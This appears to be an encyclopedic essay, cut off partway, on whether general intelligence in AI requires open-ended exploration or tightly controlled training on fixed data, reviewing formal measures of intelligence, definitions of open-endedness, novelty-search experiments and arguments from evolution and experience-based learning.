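# Does general intelligence need open, unpredictable environments or tightly controlled training?

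## What the question asks and the terms it turns on

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means the ability to perform well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike those met in training. Researchers disagree about what kind of training produces it. Some think it arises only in systems that keep exploring rich, changing worlds without a final goal. Others expect it from large models that learn from a fixed body of data and then practise on tasks their designers choose. A third group, concerned mainly with safety, holds that designers must keep training under tight control, because a system that finds its own data and tasks may pick up abilities or aims that nobody intended.

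Advocates of exploration and advocates of control are answering different questions. The first is whether general intelligence needs openness, which is about what produces capability. Someone could answer yes and still conclude that nobody should build such a system. The second is whether safety needs control, which is about risk, and answering yes is compatible with any view of where capability comes from. A person who accepts both claims has a hard engineering problem, but the claims contradict each other only if openness and control are also assumed to exclude each other.

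Even supporters of openness see some merit in that premise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, concede that open-ended systems grow less predictable by design and often lack a clear objective that a designer could adjust. They say nobody has yet solved the problem of steering such a system without ending its open-endedness. They want to solve it alongside the capability research, since people could make little use of a system they cannot direct.

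### How developers train a current system

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) outlines the usual training sequence. In pretraining, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) receives a huge collection of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly. The result is a foundation model, which has broad knowledge of language and many latent skills. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In recent systems this includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training by trial and error. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic check marks the attempt, and training makes the steps that succeeded more likely. Developers also train models to act as agents, which call tools, browse the web and run code.

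Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between the two. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage prepares a model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking a result, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts. It cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to the midtraining data, not to size or architecture. A model's gains from trial and error therefore depend heavily on the static data it was trained on beforehand, so it is hard to credit a finished system's abilities to one stage alone.

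"Environment" here means whatever supplies a learner's experience, and for an AI model it changes between stages of development. In pretraining it is a dataset, and nothing the model does alters what it receives next. In reinforcement learning the environment responds to the model's actions. It may be a game, a simulator, or a folder holding a faulty program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call reinforcement learning environments central to how the leading laboratories train. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on them within a year. After release, an agent's environment is the live web, a company's files and the people who give it instructions.

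An environment can be interactive without being open. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, call a simulator static if the set of things that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. An Atari game that starts from the same configuration every time is static. So is NetHack, a dungeon game whose layout changes with each attempt, because a predefined set of parameters governs the changes. Such a simulator can span a vast number of tasks, but, like a dataset, it is limited to the experiences its designers built into it. Their running example is a virtual assistant that books taxis and finds products. If it is trained only once, on a fixed collection of conversations, it becomes outdated as events, products and language change.

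### Measuring generality

The best-known formal account comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn each part of the phrase into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

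$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts for about a thousandth and one with a 30-bit description for about a billionth. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle that an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

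Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its score is very low because it excels in only one environment, which is fairly complex and so gets little weight, and achieves almost nothing in the rest. A crude learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, takes the action that looks best nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

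The formula has well-known problems. No program can compute K exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice of machine matters so much that scores on Hutter's own measure are "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. This objection matters to a debate about rich worlds because the measure gives agents hardly any credit for coping with them.

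The formula suits this question well because it scores a finished agent and contains no term for how the agent acquired its abilities. The test covers a wide range of environments, but the formula doesn't specify whether training must as well, which is what the two schools dispute.

Jiang and colleagues compare models over a stated set of tasks instead of giving each model an absolute score. Model A is more general than model B if A passes more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. Suppose A passes seven tasks out of ten and B passes five. A is more general only if it equals or beats B on all five. If B is better at one of them, such as translation, neither model is more general. They define an "increasingly general intelligence" as a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense, and they treat producing such a system as the same goal as producing general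 intelligence.

A model that finished its training on fixed data does not meet the definition, however able it is, because it has stopped improving. The claim that general intelligence needs endless exploration is therefore partly a matter of wording. Jiang and colleagues add that an increasingly general system will eventually overtake any system that is not increasingly general. This does not follow from continual improvement alone, because a program that masters new chess variants without end passes ever more tasks but gains no ability outside chess. The claim also requires exploration to spread across the whole range of tasks people care about.

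### What can be open and what designers can control

Writers use "open-ended" to describe the environment, the training process and what a system produces. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) uses it for the environment, describing people as living in a world with practically unbounded possibilities. Jiang and colleagues use it for the training process, in which an inner loop trains on the available data and an outer loop searches for new data or new simulator settings. Training is open-ended as long as the outer loop keeps finding more. Hughes and colleagues use it for what a system produces, such as a stream of strategies, designs or theorems.

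These properties do not always occur together. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in a closed world of one board and one set of rules. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless count its successive strategies as open-ended, because they kept surprising expert players who were learning from the earlier ones. Language models show the opposite mismatch, since their text comes from the open world of human affairs but their training set is fixed.

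In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) use "open-ended" in another sense, to mean able to adapt to problems substantially unlike those in training. That is nearly what most people mean by general intelligence. In this sense, "general intelligence must be open-ended" is true by definition, but it doesn't settle how to train a generally intelligent system. They also complain that existing open-ended systems mostly vary a single environment or a family of generated games, so even systems called open-ended have seldom encountered truly different environments.

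Control also takes several forms. Designers can separately fix the data a system learns from, its objective, its tasks and the actions it may take.

| Setting | Data | Objective | Tasks | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Fixed collection | Predict the next token | The same throughout | None |
| Reinforcement learning on code | The model's own attempts | Pass the tests | Designers' choice | Commands inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment) |
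| Self-play at Go | Games against itself | Win | One game, ever stronger opponents | Legal moves |
| Released agent with web access | Whatever it meets | The user's request | Users' choice | Whatever its permissions allow |

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes closed-ended intelligence as the case in which the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the verifier (the procedure that judges success) are all fixed in advance. The table suggests that real systems seldom fix all four. Self-play, for example, fixes the objective and the rules but not the data. A designer could also let a system invent its own tasks inside a sandbox with no outside connection. Whether training should be "open or controlled" is therefore several questions, which may have different answers.

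### Novelty and learnability

The most widely used recent definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes and colleagues. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) compares it with several others and adopts it, so people who stress the promise of open-endedness and people who stress its danger can at least mean the same thing by the term.

The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. An artifact can be anything the system turns out, from a research paper to a way of playing Go. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error, or loss, in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The symbol 𝔼 marks an average over chance. The system shows **novelty** if

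$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact: a still less predictable one comes later. The system is **learnable** if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

That is, the more the observer has seen of what came before a given artifact, the easier that artifact is to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

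Three cases with invented figures show how the conditions work. The first column of the table gives the number of artifacts the observer has already seen. Each cell gives the observer's expected loss on artifacts four, five and six, in that order.

| Seen so far | Television showing fixed noise | Television switched between unrelated channels | Designs that build on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
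| 1 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 1, 2, 3 |

Comparing the figures within a cell tests novelty, and comparing them down a column tests learnability. With fixed noise, the loss falls as the observer learns the statistics of the static, such as how often a dot is white. It levels off at 1.0 because the remaining loss is due to pure chance, and from then on the set is no longer learnable. Later frames are never harder to predict than earlier ones, so the figures within each cell are equal and the set is never novel.

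The switched television fails on learnability instead. Its figures do not change from row to row, because knowing the old channels does not help predict an unrelated new one. Whether it counts as novel depends on the channels. The invented losses rise because these channels happen to get harder to predict. If the remote control drew every channel from the same pool, the expected losses would be equal and the television would fail on novelty too. Hughes and colleagues say only that the observer "may" experience novelty.

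For the designs, the loss is T minus t. It rises along every row, because later designs lie further from what the observer knows, and it falls down every column, because each design is a step towards the next. Only this system is open-ended, although all three are unpredictable and the switched television never becomes predictable. Unpredictability can come from noise or from structure that the observer has yet to learn, and researchers have begun to measure the two separately.

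Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and over what span of time. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student would find them new and instructive, and an alien with vastly more knowledge would find nothing new in them. They judge that AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of different simulated tasks, stayed open-ended for about a month before the novelty declined.

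Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models are not open-ended, because an observer who could model the training data would eventually stop being surprised. No human can do this, and they accept that a model with broad enough knowledge may seem open-ended to people, whose memory is limited. They expect its limits to show in narrower fields such as planning. They also accept that regular retraining, or new material in a model's input, weakens their argument.

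Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the more basic problem that a system can keep producing novel, learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They instead define openness as a property of the environment, based on the minimum an agent must know about it to earn a given reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires ever more knowledge, at a steady rate. A row of ten slot machines is not open-ended because, however long the player experiments, the only useful knowledge is which machine to choose, and that takes at most 3.3 bits. Their example of an open-ended environment is an endless list of components, each of which raises or lowers the reward by a hidden amount. About one in six is worth including, so the agent always has another good one to find. Unlike the definition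 of Hughes and colleagues, this one ties openness to competence. So far, Zhu and Van Roy have worked it out only for simple choice problems like these, which are far from training a language model.

### From Turing to artificial life

The tension between control and freedom in training is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1948 Alan Turing proposed a simple machine that a teacher would educate like a child. The early lessons would teach it discipline, until it reacted in definite ways to certain commands. Proudfoot (2017) explains that Turing thought the machine must also learn "initiative".

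Turing (1950) returned to the idea in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He wrote that ordinary computation is "completely disciplined behaviour", and that intelligence presumably departs from it only slightly, without becoming random or falling into pointless loops. He thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element, because a systematic search can get stuck in a long stretch that holds no solutions. He also argued that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number given, so the pupil needs instruction in language too. Current practice, which trains on a large amount of text before using rewards, fits that reasoning well. He warned that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

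The term "open-ended" came from attempts to reproduce biological evolution in software. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, recount how artificial life researchers built worlds such as Tierra and Avida, hoping that the programs or creatures evolving in them would become ever more complex. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics to measure how far this was happening in a given world. One world, Geb, passed the strictest version of Bedau's test but clearly fell far short of nature, since its creatures learned to chase one another and little else of interest happened. Researchers then argued over whether the test or the worlds were at fault.

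The same problem arises with language models. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied communities of language-model agents that leave behind artifacts for others to build on. In two of its conditions, the agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate, but the extra novelty was mostly noise. The artifacts were simpler, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, compared with 0.73 in the best condition. *TerraLingua* therefore looks for persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity as well as novelty.

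### Necessary, sufficient or fastest

Stanley and colleagues suggested that open-endedness could be "a path to AI, or the path to AI". These two claims require very different evidence.

If openness is necessary, no system becomes generally intelligent without it, and one general system trained entirely on fixed data would refute the claim. Jiang and colleagues go further, writing that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. If openness is sufficient, it leads to general intelligence by itself. AlphaGo is a counterexample under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, who call it both open-ended and narrow. If openness is only the fastest route, a general system trained on fixed data would not refute the claim, and testing it would require comparing the time and resources each route needs. Biological evolution, the usual precedent, shows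 that an open-ended process produced general intelligence once, over billions of years. It doesn't show whether another process could do so, or do so sooner.

Authors shift between these claims, sometimes within one paper. Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness essential, but they mean that the finished superhuman system must keep making discoveries. They are more cautious about training. They grant that any such system will have consumed some total quantity of data, so a sufficient dataset is possible in principle. But they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, and they recommend their own approach as the "fastest path". A reader could accept all of this and still expect a model trained on fixed data to become generally intelligent, only later or at greater expense.

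The claim that safe AI requires tight control means that a loosely controlled system will not be safe. Tight control could be necessary in this sense without being enough to make a system safe. Evidence that control sometimes fails therefore counts against the view that control is enough, but not against the claim that it is necessary.

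## The case that general intelligence needs open-ended exploration

Arguments for open-endedness usually begin with biological evolution. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes building an algorithm that learns for itself how to produce intelligence. Clune calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced intelligence.

Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, so it produced human intelligence without having it as a goal. Many advocates of openness go further and claim that a deliberate search for intelligence would have failed. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, the computer scientists who developed the idea. Suppose someone tried to breed bacteria for intelligence by selecting the best performers on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail equally, and the tests would be useless until something about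 as clever as a human child already existed.

### Stepping stones

A test that every candidate fails gives a search no guidance. A test can also mislead a search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call deception. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls both fingers outwards. To escape, the wearer must push the fingers together, which at first seems to make matters worse. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate states on the way to a solution stepping stones. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, point out that goal-directed methods assume stepping stones will look more and more like the goal, when often they do not. A search that keeps only what looks like progress will then discard stepping stones it needs. Keeping whatever is new gives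 the search a chance of retaining them.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from those of the robots it selected. One version selected robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another, which they named novelty search, selected robots that finished far from where others had finished, regardless of the goal. As a check, a third version selected robots at random. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal.

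| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the goal-directed search needed about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so a robot has to move away from the goal before it can succeed. Using closeness to the goal to guide the search worked no better there than chance.

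The last row matters most for the wider argument. Once the outer walls were gone, a robot could count as new by wandering in a slightly different direction across empty space, and it learned nothing about the maze. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze because the walls left few ways to be new other than getting further through it. The result also depended on how Lehman and Stanley measured novelty. When they compared robots by distance from the goal instead of by location, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 runs out of 40. The best-known evidence for abandoning objectives therefore comes from a small, enclosed maze with a well-chosen measure of novelty.

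A defender of objectives could add that the score was poorly chosen, since measuring distance along the corridors would have removed the deception. But a designer needs a map to measure that distance. Lehman and Stanley make the same point about training a system on a graded series of tasks, where someone has to identify the intermediate tasks in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. The disagreement is about whether this can be done for general intelligence.

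*Abandoning Objectives* doesn't settle whether general intelligence needs open-ended exploration, because finding a way through a maze requires little intelligence. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* comes closer, because it adapted a simple T-shaped maze so that robots had to communicate, remember or learn. Goal-directed evolution often settled on simple behaviour that used none of these abilities, while novelty search often produced them. The proposed explanation is that such abilities require a network to build up structure that brings no immediate benefit. That explanation would apply to larger systems too, although these robots were very simple.

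On Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no overall target. The collection came to include recognisable insects, animals and faces. When researchers later ran the same algorithm with some of these images as targets, it failed to reproduce them.

A small neural network draws each Picbreeder image, and researchers can examine how that network works. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared these networks with others produced by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error, and found radically different internal structures. In the Picbreeder networks, one part might control a single meaningful feature, such as whether a mouth is open. Gradient descent produced networks in which control of such a feature was split among parts that also affected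 other features. If this holds for large models, open-ended search might produce knowledge that is easier to reuse in new situations, which is close to what generality means.

That condition is far from established. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls its domain a toy one and does not claim that Picbreeder's search is superior. The methods it compares also differed in more than whether they had a goal. Picbreeder's networks grew as they evolved, while gradient descent worked on a fixed structure, and human visitors chose which Picbreeder images to evolve further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The network behind one resulting picture, a skull, was much less fractured than those from gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth.

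### Algorithms that generate their own worlds

Stanley and colleagues say that methods like novelty search stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or cross a maze. But nature keeps creating new problems as well as new solutions. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and they made the giraffe's way of life possible.

Clune builds this idea into a research programme. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. He lists dozens of candidate components, from memory to planning, and doubts that anyone knows how many are missing. Even with a complete set, a very large team might need years to make them work together. Clune's alternative is to automate the search, and it has three "pillars":

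- An algorithm searches for the network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect.
- An algorithm searches for the learning method itself, so that the system gets better at learning new tasks.
- An algorithm generates the environments in which the system learns, including the rewards and the order of the tasks.

Support for the first two pillars comes mainly from the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers first wrote rules by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task, with better results. Clune expects learned architectures and learning methods to replace hand-designed ones in the same way.

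Only the third pillar requires openness, and Clune considers it the hardest and least studied. He argues that self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, cannot replace it, because the opponents improve while the world stays the same. No amount of virtual football or Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. A designer who made environments by hand would have to know which ones the agent needs and in what order, and the right order may depend on what the agent can already do.

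This is a good argument against expecting general intelligence from a narrow world, but it is weaker against a broad world that people have already made. In 2019 Clune presented a choice between assembling intelligence from parts and growing it from almost nothing. Training on a huge collection of human writing does neither, since the writing already contains the results of evolution and culture. Clune seems to have since accepted the use of such data. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 piece of his whose title says AI will go farther if it stands on the shoulders of giant human datasets.

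Clune thought his path was more likely to lead to general AI first, but he admitted to "high uncertainty" about that and recommended pursuing both paths.

### How much evolution proves

Evolution is a good guide to what will work on a computer only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why human existence is poor evidence that it didn't. Intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet whether intelligence arises on most planets that have life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never arose have nobody to record the failure.

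The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a universe has a million planets with life, and one hypothesis is that 100,000 of them produce civilisations, while another is that only one does. One school says people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist. Under either hypothesis, every observer comes from a planet where evolution produced a civilisation, so human existence does not favour either. The other school says that existing is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If civilisations are the same size, human existence then favours the first hypothesis by 100,000 to one, and the objection does little to weaken the evolutionary argument. Some philosophers distrust this reasoning because it reaches such a strong conclusion about biology without examining any biological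 evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that the selection effect cannot explain away. Human observers were bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all developed learning, memory and tool use. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. It therefore seems that fairly clever animals could evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how likely the first nervous systems were to evolve, since all these animals inherited them, or how likely clever animals were to evolve human-level intelligence.

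Timing suggests that at most one extremely improbable evolutionary step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. If many people try to pick several locks within an hour, those who succeed spend about the same time on each very hard lock and have about that much time left at the end. Earth probably had around a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which is difficult to reconcile with more than about seven extremely improbable steps in the whole history of life.

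Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. But that argument concerns whether people can build human-level AI at all, by any method. On their figures, repeating evolution directly looks hopeless. A computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second to simulate the relevant nervous systems in one year, and the fastest computer of 2012 performed 10<sup>16</sup>. A more efficient search would need far less computing power, but they could not say whether it would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

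They also reach almost the opposite conclusion to Clune's about how to make that saving. Evolution is inefficient because it also selects for traits such as immune systems and gets stuck in dead ends. They suggest engineers could avoid this with an artificial environment, quite unlike nature, that rewards abstract reasoning through a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests. The bacteria example shows that the tests cannot begin at human level, but not that no graded series exists. The precedent of evolution cannot settle the matter either, because evolution did not use such tests.

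### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described training environments by how much better a generally intelligent agent would do in them than a narrow one, and by how easily training could get from the narrow agent to the general one. On the easy-paths hypothesis, many environments lead training to general intelligence. On the hard-paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones, because training usually gets stuck at a narrow skill that earns nearly as much reward. Even an environment that favours a general agent may offer no gradual route to one.

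Ngo's main evidence was the record of AI research. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. They expected the same of Go and then of the strategy game StarCraft, but each time training produced an excellent player that could do nothing else.

Ngo also imagined giving every member of an animal species as many neurons as a human has, with no extra weight or need for food, then letting the brain evolve for a hundred million years while the body stayed the same and no humans were around. He guessed that most species would not become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some animals are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others have no limbs that could use complex tools, or would soon be clever enough to dominate their surroundings and gain little from further improvement. Human ancestors had large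 groups, long childhoods, nimble fingers and voices capable of speech, and perhaps all of these had to come together.

The thought experiment separates brain size from environment, which real evolution never did, but its answer is a guess. It also doesn't fully escape the selection effect, as Ngo recognised, because animals related to humans share much of whatever luck humans had. An AI system need not repeat the slowest parts of human evolution. Language was hard to evolve because speaking is little use until others can understand, but a model trained on text has language from the start. Ngo accepted this point. He doubted that text alone would lead all the way to general reasoning, though he was unsure, and the success of later language models is directly relevant to that doubt.

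Even if the hard-paths hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that training must be open-ended. If suitable environments are rare, an algorithm could search through a great many candidates, as Clune proposes. Designers could also work out which features matter and build those in deliberately, which calls for more control over training. Ngo used the hypothesis to argue that general AI might take longer than people expected, and it supports that conclusion better than it supports open-ended training.

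### Endless improvement and a fixed level

Jiang and colleagues claim that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. They defend the two directions of this claim separately, without relying on evolution.

For the "if", they assume that an agent remembers its past solutions and keeps finding new challenges indefinitely, so it can be expected to build up a broad range of abilities. The argument needs both assumptions. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, and an agent that finds new challenges but cannot learn from them gains nothing. For the "only if", they argue that an agent that explores less thoroughly cannot be expected to acquire more abilities than one that explores more. This only compares more exploration with less, so the conclusion that exploration must be endless also depends on their definition,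 which excludes any system that has stopped improving.

The necessity claim therefore doesn't apply to any fixed level of ability. Suppose human-level generality means passing 1,000 varied tests, some unlike anything in training. An endlessly improving system passes the last of these tests after training on a finite amount of data. If training stopped there, the system would no longer be "increasingly general", but it would be as general as a human. An advocate of exploration can fairly reply that the choice and order of that data depended on the learner's mistakes, so nobody could have known beforehand what to collect. That is a claim about efficiency, and experiments can test it.

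Jiang and colleagues do make a substantive claim that doesn't rest on the definition. Retraining on newer data can keep a model up to date, but someone still has to decide what to collect. They call this decision exploration and say that either the system or its designer can make it. By that standard, a company whose staff keep looking for gaps in a model and gathering data to fill them is already exploring, even if the model chooses none of the data and every training run uses a fixed dataset. Counting the designer's decisions makes the claim easier to accept, but the claim then no longer requires a system that chooses its own experience.

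### From the finished system to its training

Hughes and colleagues reason backward from a superhuman system, which by definition would outperform every human at a wide range of tasks. Humans make discoveries and build on them, so such a system must do so too, which makes it open-ended in their sense.

This much is plausible, but it concerns superhuman intelligence. A person is generally intelligent without making endless discoveries. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that the open-endedness of human technology relies on collective memory. Open-endedness on that scale may be a property of a whole society of minds rather than of any single mind.

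It is harder to show that training must be open-ended, because a system may need a property in use without needing it in training. Chemistry students, for example, can learn from a fixed syllabus and go on to make discoveries. Hughes and colleagues recognize this, but offer two reasons for thinking that passive training on human data is unlikely to produce an open-ended system. First, discovery depends on experience, since a system that keeps producing things that are new to an observer must adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer has since learned. Second, the data don't show how to make discoveries, because people seldom record the false starts and revisions that led to the finished ideas in books and websites.

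The first reason shows that a system must adapt while it is working, but not that its training must have been open-ended. A model with fixed weights can still respond to whatever is in its input, including a record of its own earlier attempts. Hughes and colleagues allow that a model could produce open-ended combinations of ideas in this way if something outside it checked the results.

The second reason is stronger, and current practice gives it some support. In midtraining, developers use records of agents at work, which contain the kind of trial and error that finished documents leave out. Someone had to let agents act to produce those records, but once the records exist, they are a fixed dataset that a new model can learn from without exploring. Hughes and colleagues have shown that someone must gather experience, but not that each general system must gather its own.

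They also made a prediction that does not depend on this step. In 2024, they wrote that models improved only by scaling up on passive data would "soon plateau" short of superhuman intelligence.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect a similar limit. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating people can make a system competent in many fields but probably can't take it beyond the best human work. They say that the data that could still improve a strong system are running out, and that existing data don't contain new theorems or technologies. They think a better source of data must improve as the learner does. Data generated by any fixed procedure will soon be too easy, they argue, whereas an agent that acts and observes the results gets harder and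 more informative experience as it becomes more capable.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then produced a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps.

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn from experience in the wider world, over months or years instead of in short conversations. This would also require rewards based on the consequences of an agent's actions. A human expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A cookery assistant would instead learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, and a fitness assistant from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Silver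 and Sutton also argue that systems need experience to correct errors inherited from people. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can go beyond the human examples it began with, but it is not evidence that a system needs an open world to do so, because formal mathematics has fixed rules and an exact test of success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Their essay only sketches a solution, in which a second learned system would turn a user's goal into a reward and adjust that reward according to the user's satisfaction.

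Silver and Sutton share Stanley and Lehman's enthusiasm for exploration, but they keep the objectives that Stanley and Lehman want to abandon. They repeat an argument that a single simple reward could be enough to produce broad intelligence in a complicated environment, because success there requires many skills. If they are right, general intelligence does not need a search without objectives. Stanley and Lehman's view implies that a fixed reward will often lead a learner into a dead end, however rich the world is.

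Silver and Sutton credit human data with "a sweeping level of generality", but they think it cannot supply the ability to discover things nobody knows. They therefore argue that superhuman ability needs experience, and they come close to conceding that generality can be reached without it.

### A world larger than the learner

Sutton and Khurram Javed make a further argument that does apply to breadth. Their big world hypothesis is that the world will always be far larger and more complicated than any agent in it. More computing power doesn't change this, because the world also contains other agents and computers, which grow more complex too. No agent can therefore store the right response to everything in advance, so it must use approximations and keep revising them.

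Continued learning helps an agent when the world contains more facts than it can hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million facts, an agent can hold a thousand, and only about a thousand matter in any one place. If the agent learns once and then stops, it knows the same 0.1 per cent of the facts wherever it goes. If it keeps replacing old facts with ones about its current surroundings, it can know nearly everything it needs. The world will seem to this second agent to be always changing, even if the world's laws stay the same.

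The case assumes that facts are separate items, but real knowledge can often be compressed. Someone who understands the rules of arithmetic doesn't need to store every sum. A fixed model that has learned enough general principles could look up local details when it needs them, in documents or in its own notes. Silver and Sutton would count this as learning from experience, since their definition of adaptation includes responding to new input without any change to the model's parameters. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good reason for a general system to keep adapting after its release, but a much weaker reason to think that it must invent its own tasks or that its original training must be open-ended.

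Silver is now pursuing the experience-based approach at his company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton and Javed are pursuing their own version at Oak Lab. Their case would be stronger if one agent kept gaining abilities in unrelated fields through its own experience after a comparable model trained on fixed data had stopped improving. Another superhuman player of a single game would add little, because AlphaGo and its successors have already shown that experience can take a system past human skill within fixed rules.

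## The case that scaled training on fixed data is enough

Many developers of large language models think that a learner doesn't need to explore the world if it can study a large enough record of people doing so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), takes a version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes most techniques of modern AI as ways to harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. In Ngo's terms, this is an easy-paths view because it treats ordinary text as an environment that leads training towards general skills.

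### What a predictor has to learn

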